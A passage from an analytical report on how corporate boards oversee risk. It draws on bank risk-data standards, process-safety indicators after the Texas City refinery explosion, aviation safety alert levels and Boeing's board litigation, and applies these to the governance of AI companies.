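Few banks have met the full standard. The first group of large banks had until January 2016, and A-Team Insight reported that supervisors found only one that had fully complied. *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation* put the number at three at the end of 2017. The Basel Committee's April 2020 report found none. The latest count, in its *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), is two out of 31 banks, based on data from June 2022. No single principle was fully in place at all 31.

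The count makes banks look worse than they are, because it includes only banks that scored the maximum of four on every principle. Most scored three or four on most principles. But the average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, according to a calculation by the accounting firm PwC cited by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Scores for timeliness and for the accuracy of reports fell. Some of the decline may reflect closer inspection by supervisors and weaknesses that the pandemic exposed.

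The Basel Committee blamed old and fragmented computer systems, manual work, and projects that received too little money and board attention. Its latest statement, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), gives no new count. It reports that some banks still struggle to produce accurate reports at short notice in a crisis, when directors most need them, and suggests that banks practice in calmer times.

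AI companies have an easier task in one respect, because each has a small number of frontier models and could keep a complete list of them fairly easily, while a large bank has to combine millions of loans and trades. But banks have had more than ten years and close supervision to get their data right, and most still fall short, so directors of AI companies should ask how staff produced a figure before relying on it.

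### Whether the rules are worth the cost

American regulators have recently become less convinced that detailed rules of this kind help. OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, which would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. The OCC described its own standards as extremely prescriptive and argued that boards would oversee strategy and major risks better if they spent less time meeting them. It estimated the paperwork at 3,776 hours per bank, or a little under two people working full time for a year, which is small for a bank of that size. The standards probably burden banks more by taking up the time of directors and senior executives.

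The Financial Services Forum's *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026) asks the OCC to abolish the standards, arguing that they put documents and procedure ahead of finding and reducing risk. The Forum represents the biggest banks, which the proposal would still cover, so it has an obvious interest in abolishing them. Its criticism is still fair, because a bank can hold every required meeting and approve every required document while its limits are too loose to restrain its risk-taking.

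As of August 24, 2026, the $50 billion threshold was still in the OCC's published standards. An April 2026 amendment removed reputation risk from the risks that a bank's framework has to cover. Regulators are also changing what their examiners may criticize. Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026) describes a rule, effective November 2, that ties formal criticism to material financial harm, so faults in policies, processes or documents alone will not be enough. This saves banks from arguing over paperwork, but a missing escalation procedure does no financial harm until the bank needs it.

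### Evidence from the 2007–08 crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Journal of Finance, 2013) is the best-known study of whether stronger risk functions help. They used public filings to score the risk functions of large listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, that officer was a senior executive paid well relative to the chief executive, and the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

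Companies that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, meaning that their share prices fell less on their worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that, over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

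Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that the results reflect banks hiring powerful risk officers only after losing money. It does not rule out a common cause. A cautious board might both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid risky mortgages, and its bank would have done well in the crisis even if the risk officer had done nothing. Because nobody can assign risk officers to banks at random, the study cannot show how much a reckless bank would have gained by appointing a strong one.

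The score also measures the standing of the people in charge of risk and reflects little of the limits they enforced, so it supports the OCC's rules on the risk unit's independence more directly than its rules on limits and quarterly reports. JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank and Wells Fargo all had formal arrangements for managing risk before their failures, so such arrangements are not enough to prevent them.

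### What AI companies cannot copy

The invented bank could estimate that it would lose 7.5% of its property loans in a recession because banks have decades of records on borrowers who defaulted, including in past recessions. Such records can mislead, as American mortgage lenders learned when house prices fell across the country. But an AI company has no comparable record for the harms its directors most fear. Even if it knows that a model scored 60 on a test of biological knowledge, it has no past cases from which to estimate how much that score raises the chance of an attack. Its limits on evaluation scores therefore have to rest much more on expert judgment.

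AI companies also lack a common unit. The bank's board could set a total and divide it because every risk was measured in money. Adding a score on a biology test to a score on a hacking test gives no meaningful total, so an AI company's board cannot move unused room from one limit to another, as the bank could with its reserve. Each danger needs its own limit, but checking the limits separately may miss combined risk, because a model just below four limits can be more worrying than a model close to only one.

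The idea of risk capacity is even harder to apply to AI companies. A bank's capital absorbs its losses, so it limits how much risk the bank can accept. Regulators, not boards, set the minimum amount of capital because bank failures also hurt outsiders. An AI company has no reserve that could cover the harm from a catastrophe, and most of the people harmed would have no connection to the company. If its directors set a risk appetite by themselves, they are deciding how much risk other people will bear.

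A bank can usually undo part of a breach by selling loans or letting them run off, even at a loss. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that someone has stolen, so its triggers need to leave more room before the limit.

Money laundering and misconduct are closer precedents for AI risk than lending is, because banks have to control them without a reliable forecast of the damage. The Financial Stability Board says that limits on such risks should still be measurable, if necessary through qualitative assessments. An AI company could do the same by stating which safeguards must be working before it deploys a model and having a unit independent of the developers check them. It could also adopt the OCC's rule that the risk unit must report its disagreements with the chief executive to the board, since that doesn't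 require risk figures.

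## Leading indicators in process safety after Texas City

Even when directors cannot express a danger in dollars, they can ask whether the safeguards against it are working. Refineries and chemical plants have long measured this. Much of their current method comes from the 2005 accident in Texas City, after which investigators asked why the owner's safety figures had looked so good.

### The explosion and the injury rate

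On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for gasoline. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the workers pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only a short span near the bottom, and it showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling. A separate high-level alarm did not sound.

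Liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure forced open the relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to an old drum and stack that opened to the air, with no flare to burn off the vapor. The liquid shot out of the stack and formed a vapor cloud, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured 180 people.

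BP judged safety at Texas City mainly by its injury rate, the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers a year. In calculating it, BP counted a death the same as an injury. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" rate to the executive in charge of refining. Three people died in accidents there that year, and a fire in March caused $30 million of damage. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might be the best ever.

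The injury rate mostly reflects slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which are common and usually hurt one person at a time. Engineers call preventing these accidents "personal safety" and preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases "process safety." Process safety depends on things like pipe thickness, working instruments and trained operators. A refinery can therefore cut its injury rate with better footwear and stricter driving rules while its pipes corrode. Workers at Texas City told consultants in late 2004 that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe.

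BP's vice president for refinery safety said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved. The federal workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with many injuries.

### The data BP already had

BP had better information than the injury rate. The refinery's process safety group tracked equipment inspections, relief valve tests and whether staff had finished the repairs and changes that earlier reviews called for. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, James Baker, obtained more figures when it reviewed BP's five American refineries.

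| Texas City measure | 2002 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Releases from pipes, tanks and other equipment ("loss of containment") | 399 | 607 |
| Process safety action items closed (target 90%) | 95% | 79% |
| Overdue equipment inspections | 2,105 | 1,788 |

The number of releases rose by half in two years. The refinery's process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since 2003, when BP removed it from the bonus formula. For 2003–04, the only safety measure in the site's bonus plan was the injury rate.

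Between 2003 and 2004, the number of pressure vessels overdue for inspection at the refinery rose from 548 to 696, and the number of overdue tanks rose from 9 to 342. The refinery had no figure for pressure vessels in 2002, and it did not track overdue inspections of whole piping systems. A director who saw only the total number of overdue inspections would have been reassured, because the total fell.

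Managers had also warned in the refinery's 2005 safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

### What reached BP's board

Little of this reached the directors. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP's managers sent senior executives and the board safety reports that did not cover the refinery's three major accidents. The Baker panel reported that BP's central safety staff told a board committee in 2003 that they would monitor overdue inspections and releases across the company, but their next annual report to the committee included neither.

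Managers also combined the figures as they passed them up, so formal reports to the division that ran refining no longer showed each refinery's results separately. Averaging Texas City with four other plants could hide a bad trend there. The Basel Committee's principles guard against this by requiring banks to be able to break a total down by business.

The Baker panel concluded that there was a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked. It found that the board had not ensured that managers ran an effective system. The panel judged the board against best practice, and its terms of reference excluded assigning blame. Unlike Blue Bell's board, BP's had a committee that received regular safety reports, but those reports lacked the right figures.

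The Chemical Safety Board went further and found that BP's board had not overseen safety effectively. No director was responsible for checking how BP prevented major accidents, and none had a background in refining or process safety. The Chemical Safety Board also blamed cost-cutting by senior executives, while the Baker panel said it did not have enough information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety.

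The panel recommended a set of leading and lagging indicators for BP's managers, chief executive and board. It also told the board to hire an independent monitor to report to the directors every year for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) wanted BP to add a director with process safety expertise. BP appointed several directors to oversee process safety, and the company's indicators came to include releases and overdue inspections, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*.

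### Counting the same thing

The Baker panel had trouble comparing BP's refineries because the refineries counted overdue pipe inspections differently. Some counted whole piping systems. Others counted each point where staff measure the thickness of the pipe wall, and one system can have thousands of these. The refinery at Whiting, Indiana, counted both, and in 2003 it had 442 overdue piping systems, or 68,164 overdue measuring points. Either count is defensible, but a board could not tell which of two refineries was further behind if one reported systems and the other reported points.

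A very good figure also needs checking, because it can result from poor record-keeping as well as good maintenance. The refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, reported no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004 and only a handful in 2005, but the panel's consultants visited and found several vessels and numerous pipes overdue. The panel questioned whether the figures were valid, although it thought the refinery had a very open and trusting safety culture.

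### Pairing a leading and a lagging measure

BP had received an earlier warning about injury rates. After three incidents in 2000 at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that BP had relied too much on these rates. BP acknowledged that they could give a "false sense of security".

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, then published a general method in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), often called HSG254. Its main idea is "dual assurance", giving every critical safeguard one leading and one lagging indicator. The method has six stages. A company appoints people to run the work and decides which operations to cover. For each safeguard, it defines what success looks like and picks a lagging indicator that would reveal a failure. It then works out which routine tasks keep the safeguard working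 and picks a leading indicator for the most important of them. The last two stages are to collect and report the data, and to review whether the indicators are still the right ones.

The pairs below illustrate the method with safeguards that failed at Texas City. They are not taken from the guide.

| Safeguard | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge and alarms on the tower | Share of scheduled instrument checks that staff completed and the instruments passed | Number of times the liquid rose above the gauge's range |
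| Relief valves and drum | Share of relief valves tested on time | Number of times flammable material came out of the stack |
| Startup procedure | Share of startups with a full safety review beforehand | Number of startups in which operators departed from the procedure |

BP could have calculated the lagging indicator for the gauge from records it already kept. The Chemical Safety Board examined five years of computer data and found that the liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's startups. In nearly half, it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them. BP had also investigated only two of eight earlier releases from the unit's disposal system as safety incidents.

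A pair of measures is more useful than either one alone because a mismatch between them can reveal a problem. If staff complete every instrument check but alarms still fail in use, the checks are testing the wrong thing or staff are signing for checks they did not do. The second problem occurred at Texas City, where staff ticked off critical startup steps they had not completed. If checks are late but nothing has failed yet, the plant may have been lucky.

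In this method a lagging indicator can also count near misses, such as a tower that overfills without catching fire.

### The four tiers

The Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers, the main refinery union, to write a standard set of indicators together. The API published the set in April 2010 as Recommended Practice 754, which arranges indicators in four tiers, from serious accidents at the top to routine upkeep at the bottom.

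| Tier | What it counts | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the most serious consequences, or above a set quantity | A leak that kills a worker or forces neighbors to shelter indoors | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences, or above a smaller quantity | A leak that injures a worker who does not need time off | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens, or a test finds a pipe thinner than its limit | Inside the plant |
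| 4 | Upkeep of safety systems and working discipline | Overdue inspections, training or action items | Inside the plant |

The March 2004 fire at Texas City shows how one problem can move up through the tiers. In 2003 an inspector recommended examining the pipe at a furnace outlet, and nobody did, which is a Tier 4 failure. Staff later found that piping there had thinned, a Tier 3 finding, but restarted the unit without repairing it. The pipe then ruptured and caused the $30 million fire, which would be a Tier 1 event. Managers had two chances to prevent the fire, but a report limited to Tier 1 events would not have shown them either one.

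In this report's terms, most Tier 4 measures are leading indicators and Tier 1 counts are lagging ones. A Tier 3 count also works as a key control indicator (KCI) because it shows how often a safeguard failed or was triggered.

### Calculating a rate

A large refinery will tend to have more releases than a small one, so the standard converts Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts into rates:

**rate = number of events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked**

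The 200,000 comes from the injury rate and is the number of hours 100 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each. A hypothetical refinery with 1,800 employees and 800 contractors, about as many as Texas City had at the time of the explosion, would have 5.2 million work hours a year. If it had two Tier 1 events in a year, its rate would be 2 × 200,000 ÷ 5,200,000, or 0.077 events per 100 workers.

The standard counts contractors' hours and accidents. Everyone who died at Texas City was a contractor. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2012 assessment of the standard, *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, praised the inclusion of contractors because they can be half the workforce and often work during startups and shutdowns, when risks are high.

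Hours worked measure exposure to injuries better than exposure to explosions. If builders work another 1.3 million hours on a new office at the invented refinery, its rate falls to 0.062, although its pipes are no safer. A director who sees a rate improve should ask whether the number of events fell or the hours rose.

The basic rate also counts a small fire and a disaster as one event each. Companies can therefore calculate a severity rate, one of the Tier 1 measures in the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Process Safety Metrics*. They give each event points for its consequences, add up the points, and divide by hours as in the basic rate.

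A harder problem is that serious events are rare. If releases happen independently and a refinery's true average is *m* Tier 1 events a year, the chance of exactly *k* events in a given year is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ ÷ *k*! (the Poisson distribution). The table compares a refinery that averages one event a year with one whose average has doubled to two.

| True average | Chance of no events | Chance of one or two | Chance of three or more |
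|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| 2 a year | 14% | 54% | 32% |

If the board set a trigger of three events a year, the doubled risk would set it off in only about one year in three. The doubled risk would set off a trigger of two in 59% of years, but that trigger would also give a false alarm in 26% of years at the refinery whose risk had not changed.

Larger counts are less prone to this problem. If the true rate of releases at Texas City had stayed the same, the counts for 2002 and 2003 would typically have differed by about 30. Instead, the count rose by 94, then by another 114 the next year. These increases are too large to be chance, but they could still reflect better reporting, because a refinery's count rises when staff start to admit to small leaks. The safety plan for 2005 listed fear of reporting incidents as a risk, so the true number may well have been higher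 than 607.

### The fate of the standard

The Chemical Safety Board made the same criticism about small numbers in 2012. It found that most individual sites, and possibly most companies, would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events for the counts to work as indicators, and that the standard did not address statistical validity. The standard gives the public comparable figures only for these two tiers. Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures cover more frequent events, but the standard does not make them public, and companies can define them for themselves, so outsiders cannot compare them.

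The agency listed nine shortcomings in all. Two of the others were that the standard did not count leaks that stayed below its thresholds because safeguards had worked, and that it did too little to protect employees who report near misses. The agency still classed the API's response as acceptable for the time being because a revision was due.

Its criticism of the drafting committee may be the part most relevant to other industries. Company representatives heavily outnumbered everyone else, so refiners largely wrote the measures by which the public would judge them. The United Steelworkers walked out in August 2009 in protest at the imbalance. The committee had no regulators, community leaders, environmental groups or statisticians, and very few people from industries such as nuclear power that had used indicators for longer.

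The API published a third edition in April 2021. It made severity weighting compulsory, adopted an international system for classifying chemicals, added detail to the recording of causes and extended data collection to chemical plants that do not use petroleum. In October 2022 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action" (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2022). The agency accepted that the API had invited a wide range of groups, but noted that community leaders, regulators, environmental groups, scientists and other experienced industries were still missing. It did not revisit statistical validity in its decision.

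The U.S. Chemical Safety Board closed the union's half of the recommendation five months later, reasoning in its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) that the union had joined 10 of the 11 meetings and calls before withdrawing. The board thus gave the union credit for taking part, though the union had left because it thought taking part could not change the outcome.

### Whether the indicators predict accidents

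American refiners' trade associations collect Tier 1 and Tier 2 counts from their members and have reported lower rates than in the early years of the standard. That is encouraging, but the companies report the figures themselves. After Texas City, refineries also moved trailers away from dangerous units, replaced open stacks with flares and limited working hours, and nobody can separate the effect of the indicators from that of these changes.

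Some accidents also repeated old mistakes. In 2022 a release of flammable liquid and a fire killed two workers at the refinery in Toledo, Ohio, which BP still operated. After the accident, the Chemical Safety Board told companies to learn from earlier ones, and gave overflowing vessels as an example. Years before, the Baker panel had called Toledo's rising count of releases "troubling". In 2005 Toledo had 99 releases, while the next highest of the four refineries other than Texas City had 17. The 17-year gap is far too long to treat the rising count as a successful prediction, but the case is one more reason to ask what happened after somebody noticed the trend.

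The argument for the lower tiers is that they count steps that can lead to a fire, such as leaks and late inspections. A refinery fire usually starts with a leak, and a leak usually comes from a poorly maintained pipe or valve. An injury from a fall is not one of those steps, which explains why the injury rate was a poor indicator of fire risk.

The Texas City figures partly support the argument. Releases and unfinished action items got worse before the explosion, but the total of overdue inspections did not. The evidence is also selective, since investigators examined the refinery's records because of the explosion. Other refineries may have had equally bad figures and no disaster.

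A fair test would be slow because it would have to follow many refineries for years, including those that never had a major accident. If one refinery in 500 suffers a disaster each year, 100 refineries would have an average of two disasters in ten years. Researchers can get an answer sooner by trying to predict leaks, which are more common. Trond Kongsvik and colleagues did this in 2011 with Norwegian offshore installations, and found that those whose staff gave worse answers in a safety survey tended to have more leaks. This supports using surveys as a warning, but it doesn't establish that they predict disasters.

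### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On April 20, 2010, managers from both companies were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made a worker miss a day of work. That evening oil and gas burst up from the well and exploded, killing 11 people.

Seven good years were weak evidence that the rig was safe. A rig with a 1 in 20 chance of a blowout every year, a risk nobody would accept, would still have about a 70% chance of going seven years without one (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70). The injury record was even weaker evidence because it did not measure well control.

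The crew did have a relevant measure that day. They tested whether the well was sealed, got an abnormal pressure reading, and accepted a mistaken explanation for it. As with a bank's limits, managers need to write down beforehand which reading stops the work. Aviation regulators have the most developed rules of this kind, with formal alert levels.

Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics, even though nine of its employees had died in the Deepwater Horizon explosion that year. BP's reforms after Texas City offered limited protection because the Baker panel had been asked only about BP's five American refineries, and drilling was a different part of the company. Directors who fix the indicators in one division after an accident should ask which other divisions still rely on the old ones.

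### Andrew Hopkins and the word "leading"

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has written books on both disasters, doubts that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is very useful. In a 2009 article in the journal Safety Science, he argued that the Baker panel and the British regulator used the terms inconsistently. A relief valve's failure in a routine test, for example, can count as either. It is a leading indicator of explosions, because nothing has exploded yet, and a lagging indicator of maintenance, because the upkeep of the valve has already failed. Hopkins concluded that companies should measure how well their controls are working and worry less about whether an indicator is leading or lagging.

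Other researchers replied in the same journal. Johnny Dyreborg defended the distinction as a claim about cause and effect. On this view, a company that calls training a leading indicator is predicting that better training will reduce some later failure, and it can check whether that happens. Urban Kjellén proposed a stricter definition, in which a leading indicator changes before the level of risk does.

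Hopkins is right about the labels, and a board gains nothing from spending a meeting sorting measures into leading and lagging. But Kjellén's definition draws attention to earlier changes that the four tiers miss, usually decisions about money or staff. By the time a refinery has hundreds of overdue inspections, its risk has already risen. Between 1992 and 1999 the owners of Texas City cut total maintenance spending by 41%. In late 2004 BP's executives demanded another 25% budget cut, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not properly assessed how such changes would affect safety. Directors are well placed to watch this kind of indicator because they already see budgets and can ask what a cut will remove without needing technical secrets.

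## Accountable executives and alert levels in aviation safety

The manager of the Texas City refinery was responsible for its safety but did not control its budget. Aviation rules are meant to prevent this by requiring the person responsible for safety to also control the money and staff. Aviation also has a standard method for deciding when a worsening safety indicator needs attention.

### Safety management systems

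The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards that its member countries are expected to write into their own laws. Its safety management standards are in Annex 19 to the treaty that founded it, and its *Safety Management Manual* (2018), also known as Doc 9859, gives detailed guidance. Both are based on the safety management system (SMS), which the American rules, known as Part 5, define as a "formal, top-down, organization-wide approach" to managing safety risk and checking that safeguards work. eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*, the government's online text of those rules, divides an SMS into four components. The table applies them to an invented airline that wants to start flying to a mountain airport.

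| Component | What the company must do | At the mountain airport |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Set measurable objectives, commit resources and define who answers for what | The policy states which managers may accept the risk of a new route |
| Safety risk management | Find hazards, judge how severe and how likely the harm is, and design controls | Staff identify strong crosswinds and propose a wind limit and extra pilot training |
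| Safety assurance | Collect data on whether the controls work | Staff track how often pilots abandon a landing there |
| Safety promotion | Train people and explain the rules to them | Pilots learn why the wind limit exists |

Before the company adopts the wind limit, it must judge whether the risk will be acceptable with the limit in place. If later data show that the limit doesn't work, the company must assess the risk again.

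The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first applied Part 5 only to scheduled airlines. Congress had told it to do so in 2010, after a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York. In April 2024 the FAA extended the rules to charter and sightseeing operators and to manufacturers that hold approval for both the design and production of an aircraft. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Existing manufacturers had to submit a plan by November 2024 and must have the system running by May 28, 2027.

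All but the smallest operators must also have a confidential system for employees to report hazards without fear of reprisal. Manufacturers must send the FAA a summary of the reports they receive every six months, so the regulator learns some of what employees think without depending on executives to pass it on.

### The accountable executive

Part 5 requires each company to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its FAA-approved operations, controls their funding and staff, and "retains ultimate responsibility" for their safety. A vice president for safety who needs someone else to approve the budget would not qualify. The executive may hold other posts and is often the chief executive.

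The accountable executive signs the safety policy, makes sure that the safety management system (SMS) works throughout the company, regularly reviews safety performance and orders corrections when it falls short. Other managers can do much of this work, and the executive must appoint enough of them to coordinate the system, monitor controls and report back regularly. But the executive remains responsible to the regulator for the result, even after delegating the work to the safety department.

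Part 5 does not define "regularly", so a company could comply with a yearly review. It also does not mention a board of directors. The executive who must correct poor safety performance also judges whether the correction was good enough, and directors are the obvious people to check that judgment. They can use the results of the company's safety reviews, which it must keep for at least five years.

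### A safety performance indicator, step by step

In aviation, a measure tracked against a target and an alert level is called a safety performance indicator. Part 5 requires companies to assess their performance against their objectives but lets them choose the method. ICAO's guidance describes the method in more detail.

The invented airline chooses to count unstable approaches that pilots continued to a landing. An approach is unstable if the plane is too fast, too high or descending too steeply when it is close to the ground. Pilots should then abandon the landing and try again, because continuing can end with the plane running off the runway. These landings are a good choice because they can lead directly to an accident, happen often enough to count, and show up in flight data whether or not the pilots report them.

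The Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's circular *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025) separates high-consequence indicators, which are based on outcomes, from lower-consequence ones, which are based on events and activities. Unstable approaches belong in the second group. A company needs both kinds for the same reason a refinery needs all four tiers.

The airline computes its rate of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings. It makes 50,000 landings a month, so if 120 of them followed unstable approaches, the rate is 120 × 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 2.4. Landings are a better base than flight hours here because each landing is one chance for an unstable approach.

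*Safety Performance Measurement*, a presentation based on ICAO's manual, gives every indicator two markers, a planned improvement and an alert trigger. The airline's rate averaged 2.0 last year, so its planned 5% improvement makes the target 1.9.

The method in ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* sets alert levels using the previous year's average and standard deviation, a measure of how far the readings typically fall from that average. The airline's monthly rates last year were 2.0, 1.7, 2.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 2.5, 2.3, 2.0, 1.8, 1.5 and 2.0. An analyst subtracts the average from each rate, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 1.08. Dividing by 12 gives 0.09, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.3.

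The alert lines are one, two and three standard deviations above the average. Under the 2013 edition of ICAO's manual, it takes fewer readings to set off an alert when they are further above the average.

| Alert line | Rate | What sets off an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Average + 1 standard deviation | 2.3 | Three months in a row above the line |
| Average + 2 standard deviations | 2.6 | Two months in a row above the line |
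| Average + 3 standard deviations | 2.9 | One month above the line |

**Compare the new readings.** The airline's first six months this year look like this:

| Month | Rate | Months in a row above 2.3 | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.1 | 0 | No |
| February | 2.4 | 1 | No |
| March | 2.2 | 0 | No |
| April | 2.4 | 1 | No |
| May | 2.5 | 2 | No |
| June | 2.4 | 3 | Yes |

Three fairly bad months in a row triggered the alert. No single month would have caused concern, since the worst only matched last July. The season explains little of the rise. Last June's rate was also 2.4, but last April's and May's were 1.6 and 2.0.

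An airline that crosses an alert level can keep flying, but someone has to find out what changed. The accountable executive has to order a correction if performance is substandard.

### What the method misses

The three alert lines are a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the airline's true rate stays at 2.0 and the monthly readings vary independently along a bell curve, chance alone will set off an alert in roughly one year in 20, which is tolerable. If the true rate rises 15%, to 2.3, each month has an even chance of landing above the first line, and the three-month rule alone has only a 58% chance of detecting the change within a year. The other two rules raise that chance slightly.

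A gradual decline is harder to catch because each year's alert lines are calculated from the previous year's data. If this year ends with an average of 2.35 and the same standard deviation, next year's first line will be 2.65. Three months at 2.5 set off an alert this year but would not next year. The method also gives less predictable companies higher alert lines. An airline that started with the same average but twice the standard deviation would have its first line at 2.6 this year.

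A bank's limits don't drift like this, because the bank sets them by deciding how much it can afford to lose. An airline's board could get the same protection by approving a fixed ceiling for each indicator and letting the statistical alert levels move only below it.

The choice of indicators matters just as much. SMICG, a group of aviation regulators working on safety management, repeats Annex 19's definition of safety performance as what a company or country achieves, as defined by its own targets and indicators. By that definition, a company that measures only what it does well has good safety performance. ICAO advises countries to concentrate on the areas that determine their overall safety and to tailor their measures to their circumstances. This is good advice, but it still lets organizations choose the measures used to judge them.

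### Boeing's board before and after the crashes

Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down, and a faulty sensor reading triggered it in both crashes. Shareholders sued the directors under the Caremark duty to set up and monitor a reporting system.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the case go ahead. No board committee was specifically responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, directors did not discuss it regularly, and no rule required managers to report on it. According to The D&O Diary (2021), she ruled on two grounds, that the board had allegedly set up no way to oversee safety before the first crash and that it had then allegedly ignored warning signs between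 the first and the second. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

The directors settled before trial. Under the agreement, Boeing received $237.5 million, created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, separated the posts of chief executive and chair, and promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. Managers also had to report to the board on safety.

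Under the new system, the committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. The system also produced many reports. One set tracked known risks, such as debris that workers left inside planes. Another covered incidents in service, which directors were supposed to hear about within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused emergency exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 15,000 feet. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and left out the four bolts that hold it in place, and there was no record of the removal.

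Shareholders sued again and lost. Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, found that directors had received "copious reporting" on manufacturing risks and managers' responses to them. Much of it was unrelated to the causes of the accident, and none of it contained a warning of continuing legal violations or a risk of serious harm to the company that would have obliged directors to act. She held that directors are not liable just because a general risk came true.

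The two rulings are legally consistent, but the second should not reassure directors much. Between 2018 and 2024 Boeing's board went from receiving almost no safety reports to receiving plenty, and a plane still left the factory with missing bolts. Directors knew about poor recordkeeping, unfinished jobs that traveled down the assembly line, and defective parts from Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied about 70% of each 737 MAX. In June 2023 managers told the safety committee that the rework percentage had increased by 2.4% since 2022. A director can't do much with that figure without an agreed level at which rework becomes unacceptable.

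In December 2023 managers reported that employees had filed fewer reports than the year before through Speak Up, Boeing's channel for safety concerns. The drop may also have misled directors, since employees may have been holding back concerns. Two months later the ODA Expert Review Panel, a group of outside experts, found a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers. Koenig (2024) reports that employees who checked Boeing's planes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, and the panel was at work well before the door plug blew off.

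The panel also criticized "a lack of awareness of safety-related metrics at all levels" (Gelen, 2024, *FAA Report Slams Boeing's Safety Culture as 'Inadequate and Confusing'*). A company can therefore send its directors safety figures that the people building the planes don't know about. The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations (AviationPros, 2024, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*). The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

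### Six measures and a production cap

After the door plug accident, the FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month and gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan. Boeing delivered the plan in May 2024. It included six measures of how well Boeing's factories were working, each with set criteria for corrective action.

| Measure | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Share of staff whom Boeing judges proficient at their jobs |
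| Supplier-defect rework | Hours spent fixing faults that arrived with parts |
| Supplier shortages | Missing parts per day |
| Rework per airplane | Hours spent redoing work in final assembly |
| Travelers at rollout | Jobs still unfinished when a plane leaves the factory |
| Ticketing performance | Defects per plane that staff find shortly before delivery |

Proficiency and shortages are leading indicators, since untrained workers and missing parts tend to cause mistakes later. The other four are closer to a refinery's Tier 3 because they count faults that Boeing found before they could harm a passenger. The fifth indicator is especially relevant to the door plug, which workers had opened for a repair that should have been finished earlier.

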